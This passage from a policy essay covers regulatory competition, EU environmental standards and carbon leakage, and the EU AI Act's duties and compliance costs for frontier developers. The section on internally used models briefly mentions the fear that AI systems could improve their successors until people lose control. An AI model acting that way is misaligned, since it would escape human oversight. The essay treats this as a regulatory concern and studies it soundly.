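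Tsoy's results are hard to apply to the most dangerous systems. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers smaller errors that become less frequent as firms collect more safety data. It also assumes perfect enforcement and, in its main version, a single provider. In an extension with several providers, spending on safety stays the same but providers can charge only lower fees, which suggests that a provider with strong rivals would have less profit to cover the cost of complying with a strict rule.

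All four models leave out a developer's option to withdraw from the bloc and keep selling elsewhere. Suppose a developer earns €300 million a year in profit in the bloc and €900 million in the rest of the world. If complying cost €400 million a year, it could afford to comply but would earn more by withdrawing. If other governments already required most of the same tests, the additional cost of selling in the bloc might be only €50 million a year, and it would stay.

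### Equal rules and unequal costs

Most of these calculations assume that competing firms are alike. When firms differ in size, a uniform rule can change which ones succeed. A safety programme that costs €50 million a year takes 0.5% of revenue from a firm earning €10 billion and 50% from a firm earning €100 million. Neither firm can avoid the cost by moving to another member state, but the small firm might have to close.

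Costs that grow with sales cause less of this damage. If monitoring costs 1% of revenue, the large firm pays €100 million and the small one €1 million. But developers must do much of the work on a frontier model, such as building tests for dangerous abilities, before the first sale. Trout lists such upfront costs among the reasons developers do too little safety research.

Firms could share some of the expense. Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers, to cover the major developers against catastrophic accidents. Insurers sometimes pay for safety research and spread the results, so one programme could serve several companies. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the proposal, but the argument about sharing fixed research costs does not depend on that interest.

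Rules that bind the provider of a general-purpose model can have a similar effect. If 500 businesses use a model, a €50 million safety programme at the provider works out at €100,000 per business, far less than each would spend on its own programme. In Tsoy's model, a provider with enough customers may do so much safety work that the customers need to do none.

Lawmakers can also exempt small developers. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the AI Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk and imposes additional duties. Training on that scale is expensive, so a start-up with little money will usually stay below the threshold. California's SB 1047, which never became law, also took account of how much money a developer had invested.

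A compute threshold depends on the computing power used to train a model, not on the size of the company, so a young company with one very large model faces additional duties that a large corporation training only small models escapes. The threshold can also discourage growth. If crossing it costs €50 million, a developer earning €100 million will build a larger model only if it expects the model to bring in at least €50 million more. A developer earning €10 billion would hardly consider the cost.

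Exemptions also weaken the cartel. If exempt developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, they can undercut developers above the computing-power threshold while posing similar risks. Lawmakers could lower the threshold in response, but this would burden the small firms that the exemptions were meant to spare.

### Why developers ask for rules

In September 2026, the heads of two leading American developers called for action that would cover their competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he committed his company to hosting outside evaluators with desks, badges and the freedom to publish their findings. He also asked Washington for an exception to competition law so that rival developers could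 coordinate on safety. Three days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

An exception to competition law would let developers make an agreement but would not force them to keep it, so each could still gain by secretly moving faster than the others. The exception might be enough if the developers are in the upper part of the dilemma zone and mainly need to trust one another. If each would skip safety even when its rivals did not, they would need a binding rule like the one OpenAI requested. Constantin notes that much of what Amodei describes in his post has been EU law since August 2025 for models with systemic risk, and that the post does not mention Europe.

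Developers may be making these requests because they want rules that bind their competitors too. They may believe that the race is dangerous and that a company slowing down alone would lose customers to the others, as in the dilemma zone. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators partly fits this explanation, because the company did not wait for its competitors to do the same. But hosting a few evaluators is a much smaller burden than falling behind in the race, so the promise is weak evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice alone.

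A more cynical explanation is that established companies want protection from newcomers. A duty that takes 50% of a small developer's revenue and 0.5% of a large one's could be worth more to the large developer than it costs. A company could recognize this advantage and still sincerely care about safety. The German carmaker seems to have wanted both to avoid being undercut and to profit from its technical lead, and an AI developer with a large safety team is in a similar position.

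The details of the rules developers support would be better evidence of their motives than their general statements. A company that mainly wanted protection from smaller competitors would favour expensive paperwork that applied even to small models. One that mainly feared its largest rivals could accept a high threshold, since the rules would still cover those rivals. This test can mislead, because a company worried about safety might also want a low threshold if it thought small developers could build dangerous models.

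## What European environmental rules show

European countries have regulated pollution together since the 1970s. Researchers can use their experience to test whether governments weaken their rules to attract firms, and whether a common rule stops them. Theory predicts different answers for rules about products and rules about production.

### Why laxity should spread through process standards

Process standards, which govern how goods are made, are the easier kind to undercut. Suppose Austria requires filters that add €20 to the cost of making a tonne of steel, and a neighbouring country does not. The steel from both countries is identical, so Austria has little ground for refusing its neighbour's steel, and Austrian steelworks lose customers at home and abroad. Holzinger and Knill expect a government in this position to lower its standard towards that of its competitors.

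Product standards give the strict country more power, because foreign firms must meet them too. Carmakers would rather build one version for several countries than pay to have a clean version and a dirty version approved separately. When California tightened its exhaust limits, most other American states quickly followed.

Holzinger and Knill say this upward pull depends on two conditions. First, the strict country must be able to keep out goods that break its rule, as EU and world trade law sometimes allow on health or environmental grounds. If Austria had to accept any car that was legal elsewhere, its carmakers would be no better off than its steelworks. Second, firms and governments must value a single standard more than the money a laxer one would save. The strict countries' size also matters. Von Homeyer (2001) notes in *EU Environmental Policy on the Eve of Enlargement* that reluctant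 states are more likely to accept a strict product standard if they depend on exports to the states that want it.

The theory assumes that regulation costs firms enough to change where they invest. The political scientist David Vogel, whom Holzinger and Sommerer cite, doubts this is true outside a handful of industries.

### Thirty-five years of limits

Holzinger and Sommerer tested the theory on 17 numerical standards, such as the sulphur content of fuel and the lead content of factory waste water, in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. They counted 918 changes. Governments tightened a standard 865 times and loosened one 53 times. Their figures break down as follows:

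| Type of standard | Changes | Loosened | Loosened, without the change of car test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (6 standards) | 569 | 19 | 3 |
| Process (8 standards) | 253 | 24 | 24 |
| Little effect on trade (3 standards) | 96 | 10 | 10 |
| All 17 | 918 | 53 | 37 |

In sixteen of the loosenings, the permitted figure rose but the limit did not become less strict. The EU had changed how it measured nitrogen oxides from cars, and five countries had switched from an American test to the European one.

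Excluding those sixteen, governments loosened product standards in fewer than 1% of changes and process standards in about 10%, which seems to fit the pattern that theory predicts. However, they loosened standards on motorway noise and on recycling glass and paper just as often as process standards, and competition for firms can hardly explain that. Of the 24 process loosenings, 23 concerned industrial waste water, and Holzinger and Sommerer attribute them largely to Mexico and eastern Europe. Several eastern European governments had kept extremely strict limits for their reputation without applying them, and in the 1990s they replaced these with limits that factories could meet.

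The count also weights every change equally. A country's first limit counts as a tightening no matter how lax it is. With 17 standards in 24 countries, first limits could account for up to 408 of the 865 tightenings.

The EU harmonised all six product standards but only three of the eight process standards. Those three limit sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust from large combustion plants such as power stations. Governments loosened them in one of 120 changes, compared with 23 of 133 changes to the waste-water limits that the EU had not harmonised. Common rules may have contributed to this difference, but the special circumstances of Mexico and eastern Europe would have produced much of it anyway.

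Holzinger and Sommerer also estimated which countries tightened their rules most often. Their results imply that EU members made about 39% more tightenings a year than non-members, after allowing for income, energy use and domestic politics. Separate estimates for product and process standards are each about 36%, but only the product result is statistically significant, and only barely. The process estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a third fewer tightenings to almost three times as many. The data are therefore too sparse to show whether membership had less effect on process standards, though a weak effect would be unsurprising because the EU had harmonised few of them.

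### Did the common rules prevent a race to the bottom?

Governments rarely loosened their environmental rules. This may be because they were never much tempted to undercut one another, or because the EU removed the temptation before they acted on it.

Some of the evidence favours the first explanation. A country's openness to trade had no significant effect on how often it tightened its standards, although competition should affect open economies most. Process standards rose faster in countries that had joined more international environmental agreements and in those where Greenpeace had an office. Many countries also acted before the EU did. Nine of the 24 countries limited sulphur dioxide from large combustion plants in 1983, and fourteen did in 1987, a year before the EU set its own limit. The number of countries with national rules rose before each of the six EU rules that Holzinger and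 Sommerer examined. But EU negotiations can take up to five years, so some governments may have been preparing for a rule they expected.

Holzinger and Sommerer also looked for signs that the EU harmonised to protect its stricter members from competition. They found "no clear pattern". Members' average standards were stricter than the whole group's in only about half of the cases, and governments had several other reasons to harmonise, including cross-border pollution and the removal of trade barriers.

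German policy on power stations and cars suggests how the motives can combine. According to von Homeyer, the German government firmly opposed much stricter emission limits until the Green party's first electoral successes in the 1980s changed its position. It then pressed for similar rules across Europe, partly to keep German industry from being at a disadvantage. In this account, voters created the demand for regulation, and the fear of being undercut led the government to seek a common rule. Competition had affected policy even though no country had loosened its rules.

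A count of changes leaves out limits that governments never adopted because they feared losing factories. It also covers only the law as written, and von Homeyer describes late and incomplete implementation as a particularly serious problem in EU environmental policy.

Governments can also help exposed firms without changing the headline rule. *Fair Trade and Harmonization of Climate Change Policies in Europe* (Viguier, 2000) reports that five European countries had introduced their own carbon or energy taxes, and that all five softened them, for example by exempting some sectors or charging energy-intensive industries a lower rate.

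### One rule, different costs

A common standard may also help firms in some member states at the expense of firms in others. McLaughlin and Coffey (2009), in *Trade Flow Consequences of the European Union's Regionalization of Environmental Regulations*, used business executives' ratings of environmental rules in 56 countries to estimate how the strictness of those rules affects trade. When rules became stricter, exports from poorer EU members fell sharply, while exports from richer members rose.

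McLaughlin and Coffey give two reasons why common rules can burden poorer countries more. Poorer countries tend to make cheaper goods, and a rule that adds €10 to the cost of every product raises the cost of a €50 product by 20% but that of a €200 product by only 5%. Richer countries also tend to have strict rules already, so they have less to change. McLaughlin and Coffey infer that richer members could use common rules as protection, to keep industry from moving to poorer members with lower costs.

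The paper comes from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, and relies on executives' opinions of how strict the rules were. But its reasoning does not depend on either, and it implies that poorer members have a reason to resist a common rule even if nobody can evade it.

### When competitors do not share the rule

The EU's emissions trading system is a process rule that covers firms in every member state but does not cover most of their foreign competitors. Since 2005, power stations and large factories have needed an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of allowances, and firms buy and sell them at a single price. A cement company cannot avoid that price by moving from Belgium to Poland, but it could by moving to Egypt.

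Economists call this shift carbon leakage. They usually measure it as the increase in emissions outside the regulated countries divided by the cut inside them. At a leakage rate of 20%, cutting 100 tonnes in Europe adds 20 tonnes elsewhere.

Viguier collected early predictions from nine economic models of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions. The predicted leakage rates ranged from 5% to 28%. Some of this leakage would occur even if no factory moved, because when rich countries burn less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more.

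Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, looked for relocation within companies that already had plants in several parts of the world, since these could move production most easily. They followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, including 261 that owned plants covered by the trading system. If the system were driving emissions abroad, Europe's share of emissions should have fallen in the regulated companies relative to the others. The researchers found no sign of this and ruled out a leakage rate above 14%. The regulated companies even cut their emissions outside Europe, perhaps because they used the same cleaner technology everywhere.

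The study covers only shifts within a company, so it would miss a European steelmaker losing customers to an Asian one. But Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study by Naegele and Zaklan that found no rise in net imports caused by the system. Research on foreign investment found small effects. In Italy, regulated firms opened slightly more subsidiaries abroad, and production in their foreign subsidiaries increased by more. In Germany, Koch and Basse Mama found that the system encouraged foreign investment only among a small group of firms with relatively little capital invested in plant. Koch told Clean Energy Wire, a news service, that energy-intensive industries had moved particularly little because relocating their equipment is expensive.

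A later paper, *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024), followed more than 1,500 multinationals with almost 16,000 African subsidiaries from 2010 to 2019. It found, however, that a typical increase in a company's exposure to European carbon prices (one standard deviation) raised emissions around its African sites by more than 2%. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not, emissions around French-owned sites in Africa grew about 2.4% more than those around German-owned ones.

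The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A 2% rise in Africa could equal only a small fraction of the cut in Europe, so it may be compatible with a leakage rate below 14%. The studies also use different data. Känzig and colleagues point out that companies' own reports, which the earlier study used, may omit emissions. They instead estimate emissions from maps of the area around each site, which could include emissions from neighbouring sites.

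Känzig and colleagues found little evidence that companies moved work to European countries with lower carbon prices, even though national taxes and differences in coverage made Sweden's average carbon price about five times Germany's in 2019. They suggest that companies expected European prices to converge. If so, the prospect of a common rule discouraged moves within Europe but not to Africa.

All these studies cover years when emission allowances were cheap. An allowance cost about €24.50 in 2019, whereas Sandbag's *EU steelmaking* (2026) uses a price of about €75. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues limited their conclusion to "modest differences in carbon prices", so their results are a poor guide to the effects of a much higher price.

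### Paying firms to stay, then charging imports

The EU first tried to limit leakage by giving exposed industries many of their allowances for free. According to the trade news service SteelOrbis, the number of free allowances depends on how much the cleanest 10% of plants emit in making the same product. Plants that clean need to buy few or no allowances, while dirtier plants have to buy enough to cover the difference.

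In theory, a free allowance preserves the incentive to cut emissions, because a firm that pollutes less can sell the allowance. Bruegel, an economic think tank, is sceptical of this argument. It reports that industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector, where the rules were stricter. Free allowances may not be the only reason for this gap. Another think tank, CER (2026), attributes much of the cut in power generation emissions to the switch from coal to gas and the growth of renewable energy, and steelmakers have no equally easy substitute.

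The EU is replacing free allowances in several industries with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It took full effect on 1 January 2026 and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. According to Mondaq's *European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, importers must buy certificates for the emissions released in making these goods, at a price tied to that of EU allowances. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The first certificates go on sale in February 2027.

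The levy makes a process rule work more like a product standard. A foreign steelworks can still pollute, but the levy makes its steel more expensive to sell in Europe. The change is gradual. Sandbag estimates that losing free allowances will cost a European steelmaker only €2.38 per tonne of steel in 2026 and €4.77 in 2027.

European exporters can still be undercut abroad, because a Spanish steelworks selling to Brazil pays for its carbon emissions and its rivals there may not. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, compared four remedies and found none clearly best. Refunds, extra free allowances and a slower phase-out of existing ones would protect exporters sooner but tend to weaken their incentive to cut emissions. Paying for cleaner plants would preserve that incentive but cost more. ERT (2026), a lobby group for large European companies, wants free allowances for exports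 to become permanent.

Foreign producers can also work around the levy. They can turn steel into washing machines before shipping it, which is why the Commission has proposed extending the levy to about 180 finished and semi-finished products from 2028. A company with one clean plant and one dirty one can send the clean plant's output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its emissions. Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) reports that national ministers agreed in June 2026 on rules against this practice, though the rules still need the Parliament's approval.

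The expected effect on trade is small overall. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU's CBAM*, estimate that the levy adds 0.1% to the value of EU imports, though much more for some steel and aluminium products. Modelling in the OECD's *What to expect from the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* finds that the levy reduces carbon leakage but harms European firms that use the affected materials.

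A single carbon price has not ended competition between members either. SteelOrbis reports that 15 member states paid their industries €6.9 billion in 2025 to offset the carbon costs in their electricity bills, so a factory's costs still depend on whether its government pays. The common rule is also under political pressure as it becomes more expensive. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy, lists Austria, Italy, the Czech Republic and Slovakia among the states that have suggested slowing the rise in the carbon price, extending free allowances or abandoning the system.

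### Why capital taxes went the other way

Holzinger and Sommerer note that research on capital taxation supports the theory that governments undercut one another, since competition has driven tax rates down.

The EU finds it harder to stop this kind of race because tax measures generally need the agreement of every member state, so a low-tax country can veto a common minimum that would reduce its investment. In 1992 the same requirement helped defeat a proposed EU tax on carbon and energy. Viguier reports that some governments, including Britain's, objected to giving the EU more power over taxation. Many people also feared that the tax would harm European industry if other rich countries did not adopt it. The EU later put a price on carbon through emissions trading, which it could adopt by majority vote.

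Taxes and pollution limits differ in more than the voting rule. A company can often shift taxable profits on paper without moving a factory. Voters may also notice dirty air sooner than a cut in the tax on capital. The comparison therefore supports using majority voting to get a common rule adopted, but it can't show that unanimity caused tax rates to fall.

### From factories to AI models

The distinction between product and process standards applies to AI. A developer could escape a safety duty tied to where it trains its model by moving the training, but could escape one tied to where it sells the model only by giving up the European market. The studies that found little carbon leakage cover years when carbon prices were low, so they may not show how developers would respond to expensive AI rules. The history of free allowances suggests that if AI rules became expensive, developers would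 ask for exemptions before they left.

The evidence on relocation applies less easily to AI. Steelworks are expensive to move, and the German firms that invested more abroad had relatively little fixed capital. An AI developer can move its researchers and software faster than a steelmaker can move a plant, although it can't do the same with its data centres. A border levy would also be hard to copy. Customs officers can stop a shipment of steel, but people can use an AI model over the internet from a server in another country. There is also no agreed unit for the safety work a developer skipped, whereas inspectors can estimate steel's emissions in tonnes.

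Environmental rules also followed decades of national practice, while researchers have no long record of national AI standards to compare with the AI Act.

The effect of leakage may be the biggest difference between carbon and AI safety regulation. If Europe cuts its carbon emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14, global emissions still fall by 86. Similarly, AI safety rules that some developers escape can still reduce frequent, minor harms, such as errors in a customer chatbot. The same may not be true of the most dangerous models, because a single developer outside the rules could cause a disaster that the others had paid to prevent.

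## What EU law requires of frontier developers, and what it costs

The AI Act's coverage matters if one careless developer can undo the safety work of the others. Its rules for powerful AI apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

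Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can produce language, or images or video from a written prompt. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

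### Which models carry the heaviest duties

The Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. According to the Commission's *Recital 111* page, operations used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving work out of the main training run.

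A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A provider that reserves enough computing power for a run of 4 × 10^25 operations already knows that its model will cross the threshold, so the two weeks begin before training starts.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, for example by using benchmark results or forecasts to show that it will fall well short of the best models. The developer cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses risks that the developer must manage. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

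The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* include the model's size and the quality or size of its training data. Under *Article 52*, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The power to designate such models partly addresses the worry that efficient developers could undercut their rivals by building equally capable models below the threshold, but only if the Commission notices them.

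A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the one-third threshold at present.

Because the Act defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models, a model can drop out of it without becoming safer. Suppose a model could help criminals attack a hospital in 2025. By 2027 its provider might persuade the Commission that the model was no longer among the most advanced, even though it would help criminals just as much. This may not matter if hospitals have better defences by then, but if newer models have strong safeguards, criminals may prefer the older one. A company that stayed a year or two behind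 the leaders could then avoid much of the cost of safety work while selling a dangerous product.

The fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers more models as computing power becomes cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to cross it within months.

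France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. States that host developers have the most reason to want a softer rule, as in the earlier example of a bloc with two host states. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act. In May 2026 the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page listed the threshold as "currently under review", but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026.

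### What the law demands

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also document how they trained and tested the model, share this with the AI Office on request, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform these companies, unless the model carries systemic risk.

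The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay.
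- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, such as data centres, against cyberattacks.

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable, so two conscientious developers could spend very different amounts. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a more detailed procedure.

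### From safety framework to model report

A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, explains which are acceptable, and describes the protections each tier would need. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The framework must set out who in the company is responsible for managing the risks and whether outsiders, such as governments, can influence the decision to proceed with a model.

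The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. A company that takes the full two weeks to notify therefore has at most six weeks to confirm its framework after learning that a model will cross the threshold. The company must also notify the AI Office of the framework and keep the framework up to date.

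While developing the model, the company runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing power or more people gain access. Before release, it does a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable under its own criteria. If they are not, it adds protections and assesses the risks again.

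Suppose the tests show that a new model can guide a beginner through breaking into a company's network, and the developer's framework treats this as unacceptable without safeguards. The developer might train the model to refuse such requests and monitor accounts for misuse. It would then have to test whether users could still get the same help by disguising their requests.

The company reports its measures to the AI Office in a model report. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models. It must also describe the versions the company sells or uses, and how their risks and safeguards differ.

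After releasing a model, the company monitors it on the market and takes account of serious incidents, which may lead to a new full assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a significant update to an existing model as another reason for one.

All signatories to the Code follow the same steps, but each proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A cautious company could delay a model that a bolder one would release with the same test results. Unless the AI Office challenges weak criteria, the Code will standardize procedures more than levels of safety, and careful companies could still lose business to less careful ones.

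### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission had listed 28 in April. Eight had since disappeared from the list and one had joined, but none of the eight was a frontier developer.

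Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, complaining that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Decoder, 2025, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list of signatories.

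A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still obey the Act. If it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must find another way to show the Commission that it complies with Article 55. That may mean more paperwork and less legal certainty, and Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that safety testing was not its main objection to the European rules, though a company might also sign that chapter because it already does much of the work.

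The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Until then, two companies selling similar models can face different obligations if one released its model just before the 2025 cutoff and the other just after.

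### A duty that follows the sale

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it before doing so. A developer that sells in the EU therefore cannot escape the duties by having no European office or by moving its headquarters to another country, whether inside or outside the EU.

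The Commission also addresses models that reach Europe through another company. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into a translation app and offers the app in Spain. The American developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out the model's use on the EU market. If it has, the Brazilian company becomes the provider and is responsible for a model it did not train.

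The Act's duties depend on a sale in Europe, but they also cover work done elsewhere. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage in which it learns general abilities, and includes everything the provider does to it afterwards. A developer that trains in Texas and sells in Germany must therefore assess the risks of training and protect the Texan data centre.

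The rules apply during development only if the developer plans to place the model on the EU market. The Commission's FAQ describes notification as a duty for models that companies intend to place there. On that reading, a developer training a model solely for American customers has no obligations to the AI Office, even if the training itself could endanger people in Europe.

### Models that stay inside the company

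Developers use some models internally before selling them, and may never sell others. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies increasingly use such models to help build the next generation. Some researchers fear that AI systems could improve their successors so quickly that people would lose the ability to understand or control them, which could happen without any sale to the public.

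The AI Act deals with internal use mainly in Recital 97, whose sentences are in tension. The recital exempts a model that a provider uses for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital then excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release.

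The Commission's published views settle some cases but not all of them:

| How the developer uses the model | Do the systemic-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| It sells the model in the EU | Yes |
| It uses the model internally before selling it in the EU | Probably, because the model's legal life began with pre-training |
| It never sells the model, but needs it to provide a service in the EU | Yes, in the Commission's view |
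| It uses the model only for internal research | Disputed |

The disputed case depends partly on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model together with the software and tools that let people use it. For systems, the Act applies both when a provider sells them and when it puts them into service, which includes the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. A developer could argue that letting its own researchers use a model does not place it on any market. It could also rely on the Act's exceptions for scientific research and pre-release development.

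Pistillo thinks the strongest reply begins with how developers use their models. To write code or run experiments, a model needs access to computers and other tools, which makes it part of a system. When the developer puts that system into service for its own staff, under Recital 97 the model inside it counts as placed on the market. The systemic-risk duties would then apply even if no customer used the model.

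He also considers interpreting "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business, but concedes that this would erase most of the difference between selling a model and putting a system into service. He further argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act could then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most powerful ones.

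The Commission has supported a broad reading, though not consistently. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits the exemption for internal use to models without systemic risk. The 2025 guidelines list examples of when a company has placed a model on the market. The only internal uses listed are those that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines do not repeat that systemic risk rules out the exemption. Pistillo calls the question open.

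One common arrangement is for a developer to pre-train a model, sell a cautious version in Europe and keep a more capable version for its engineers. The duties probably extend to the internal version, because the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. The model report would also have to describe any versions that the company uses itself. The duties would be hardest to apply to a model from a separate pre-training run that the developer keeps in its American offices.

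Location would matter again for such a model, because Pistillo's strongest argument depends on putting a system into service, which the Act defines by use in the EU. A company with researchers in Paris would be more exposed to it than one whose researchers all work in California. He suggests that the Act could also reach the Californian company through its coverage of foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. If the company sent its model's research findings to employees in Germany, the system that produced them might fall under the Act. This argument would fail too if the company sent nothing to Europe.

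### How heavy is the cost?

Articles 53 and 55 specify what developers must do, but not how much they must spend. A company can use one framework for several models, but it must assess each model with systemic risk and keep assessing it after release. The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods, which could reduce the cost, and allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies.

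A rough calculation, in which a full assessment costs $20 million whatever the model's size, shows how much size matters. If a developer rents chips for $2 an hour and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run at the threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million.

| Training operations | Training cost | Assessment as a share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
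| 10^25 | $14 million | about 140% |
| 10^26 | $140 million | about 14% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | about 1.4% |

These figures illustrate the relationship and are not estimates of what developers pay. They leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so an assessment would be a smaller share of the full development cost. The Code also calls for scrutiny in proportion to a model's risk, which should make assessments cheaper for less dangerous models. Still, any cost that does not grow with training will be proportionally largest for models just above the threshold. This makes French and German requests for a higher threshold understandable, whatever their effect on safety.

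A fixed cost also takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. For a large developer, a delay could cost more than the assessment. If it expected a model to earn $50 million a month in Europe, a one-month delay would put that revenue at risk, though it might recover some of it later.

The cost of the Act includes only work that developers would not have done anyway. Leading developers already had their own safety policies, and Pistillo cites commitments in those policies to test whether models could automate AI research. If a developer would have spent $15 million of the $20 million without the Act, the Act costs it only $5 million. California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so a developer subject to SB 53 may be able to use some of the same work to comply with both laws.

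Other burdens are new. Before the Act, no developer had to notify the Commission of a large training run, submit a model report to the AI Office or report serious incidents to it. CSET judges that the Code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", which suggests that developers must do more than send regulators existing documents. Developers also lose some freedom, because a company can relax its own safety policy when a competitor gets ahead but cannot relax a legal duty.

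Governments pay a smaller share of the cost than they would if each member state supervised frontier models itself, because the AI Office supervises them for the whole EU. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to reach 200. They also urged the Commission to recruit as Britain's AI Security Institute does, by approaching specialists directly and paying them far more than usual government salaries.

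## Why member states accepted the AI rules, and why they later delayed some

Three of the governments that approved the frontier duties in 2024 had tried to remove them a few months earlier. This is surprising if governments valued the AI Act for its uniformity, because the duties also bound their companies' competitors. Governments' plans from before the EU had a common rule help show what they wanted from one.

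### National plans before the Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it expected member states to write their own AI laws if the EU did nothing. It feared that small companies would then struggle to sell across borders. An Estonian start-up, for example, might never enter the Spanish market if it first had to study another set of rules.

The Commission also described a race to the bottom. It reasoned that AI developers are mobile and could move to the member state with the lightest rules, then serve the whole EU from there. Stricter states might respond by restricting products from that state, which would divide the market further. Undercutting was part of the official case for the Act, but the Commission treated it mainly as a cause of fragmentation.

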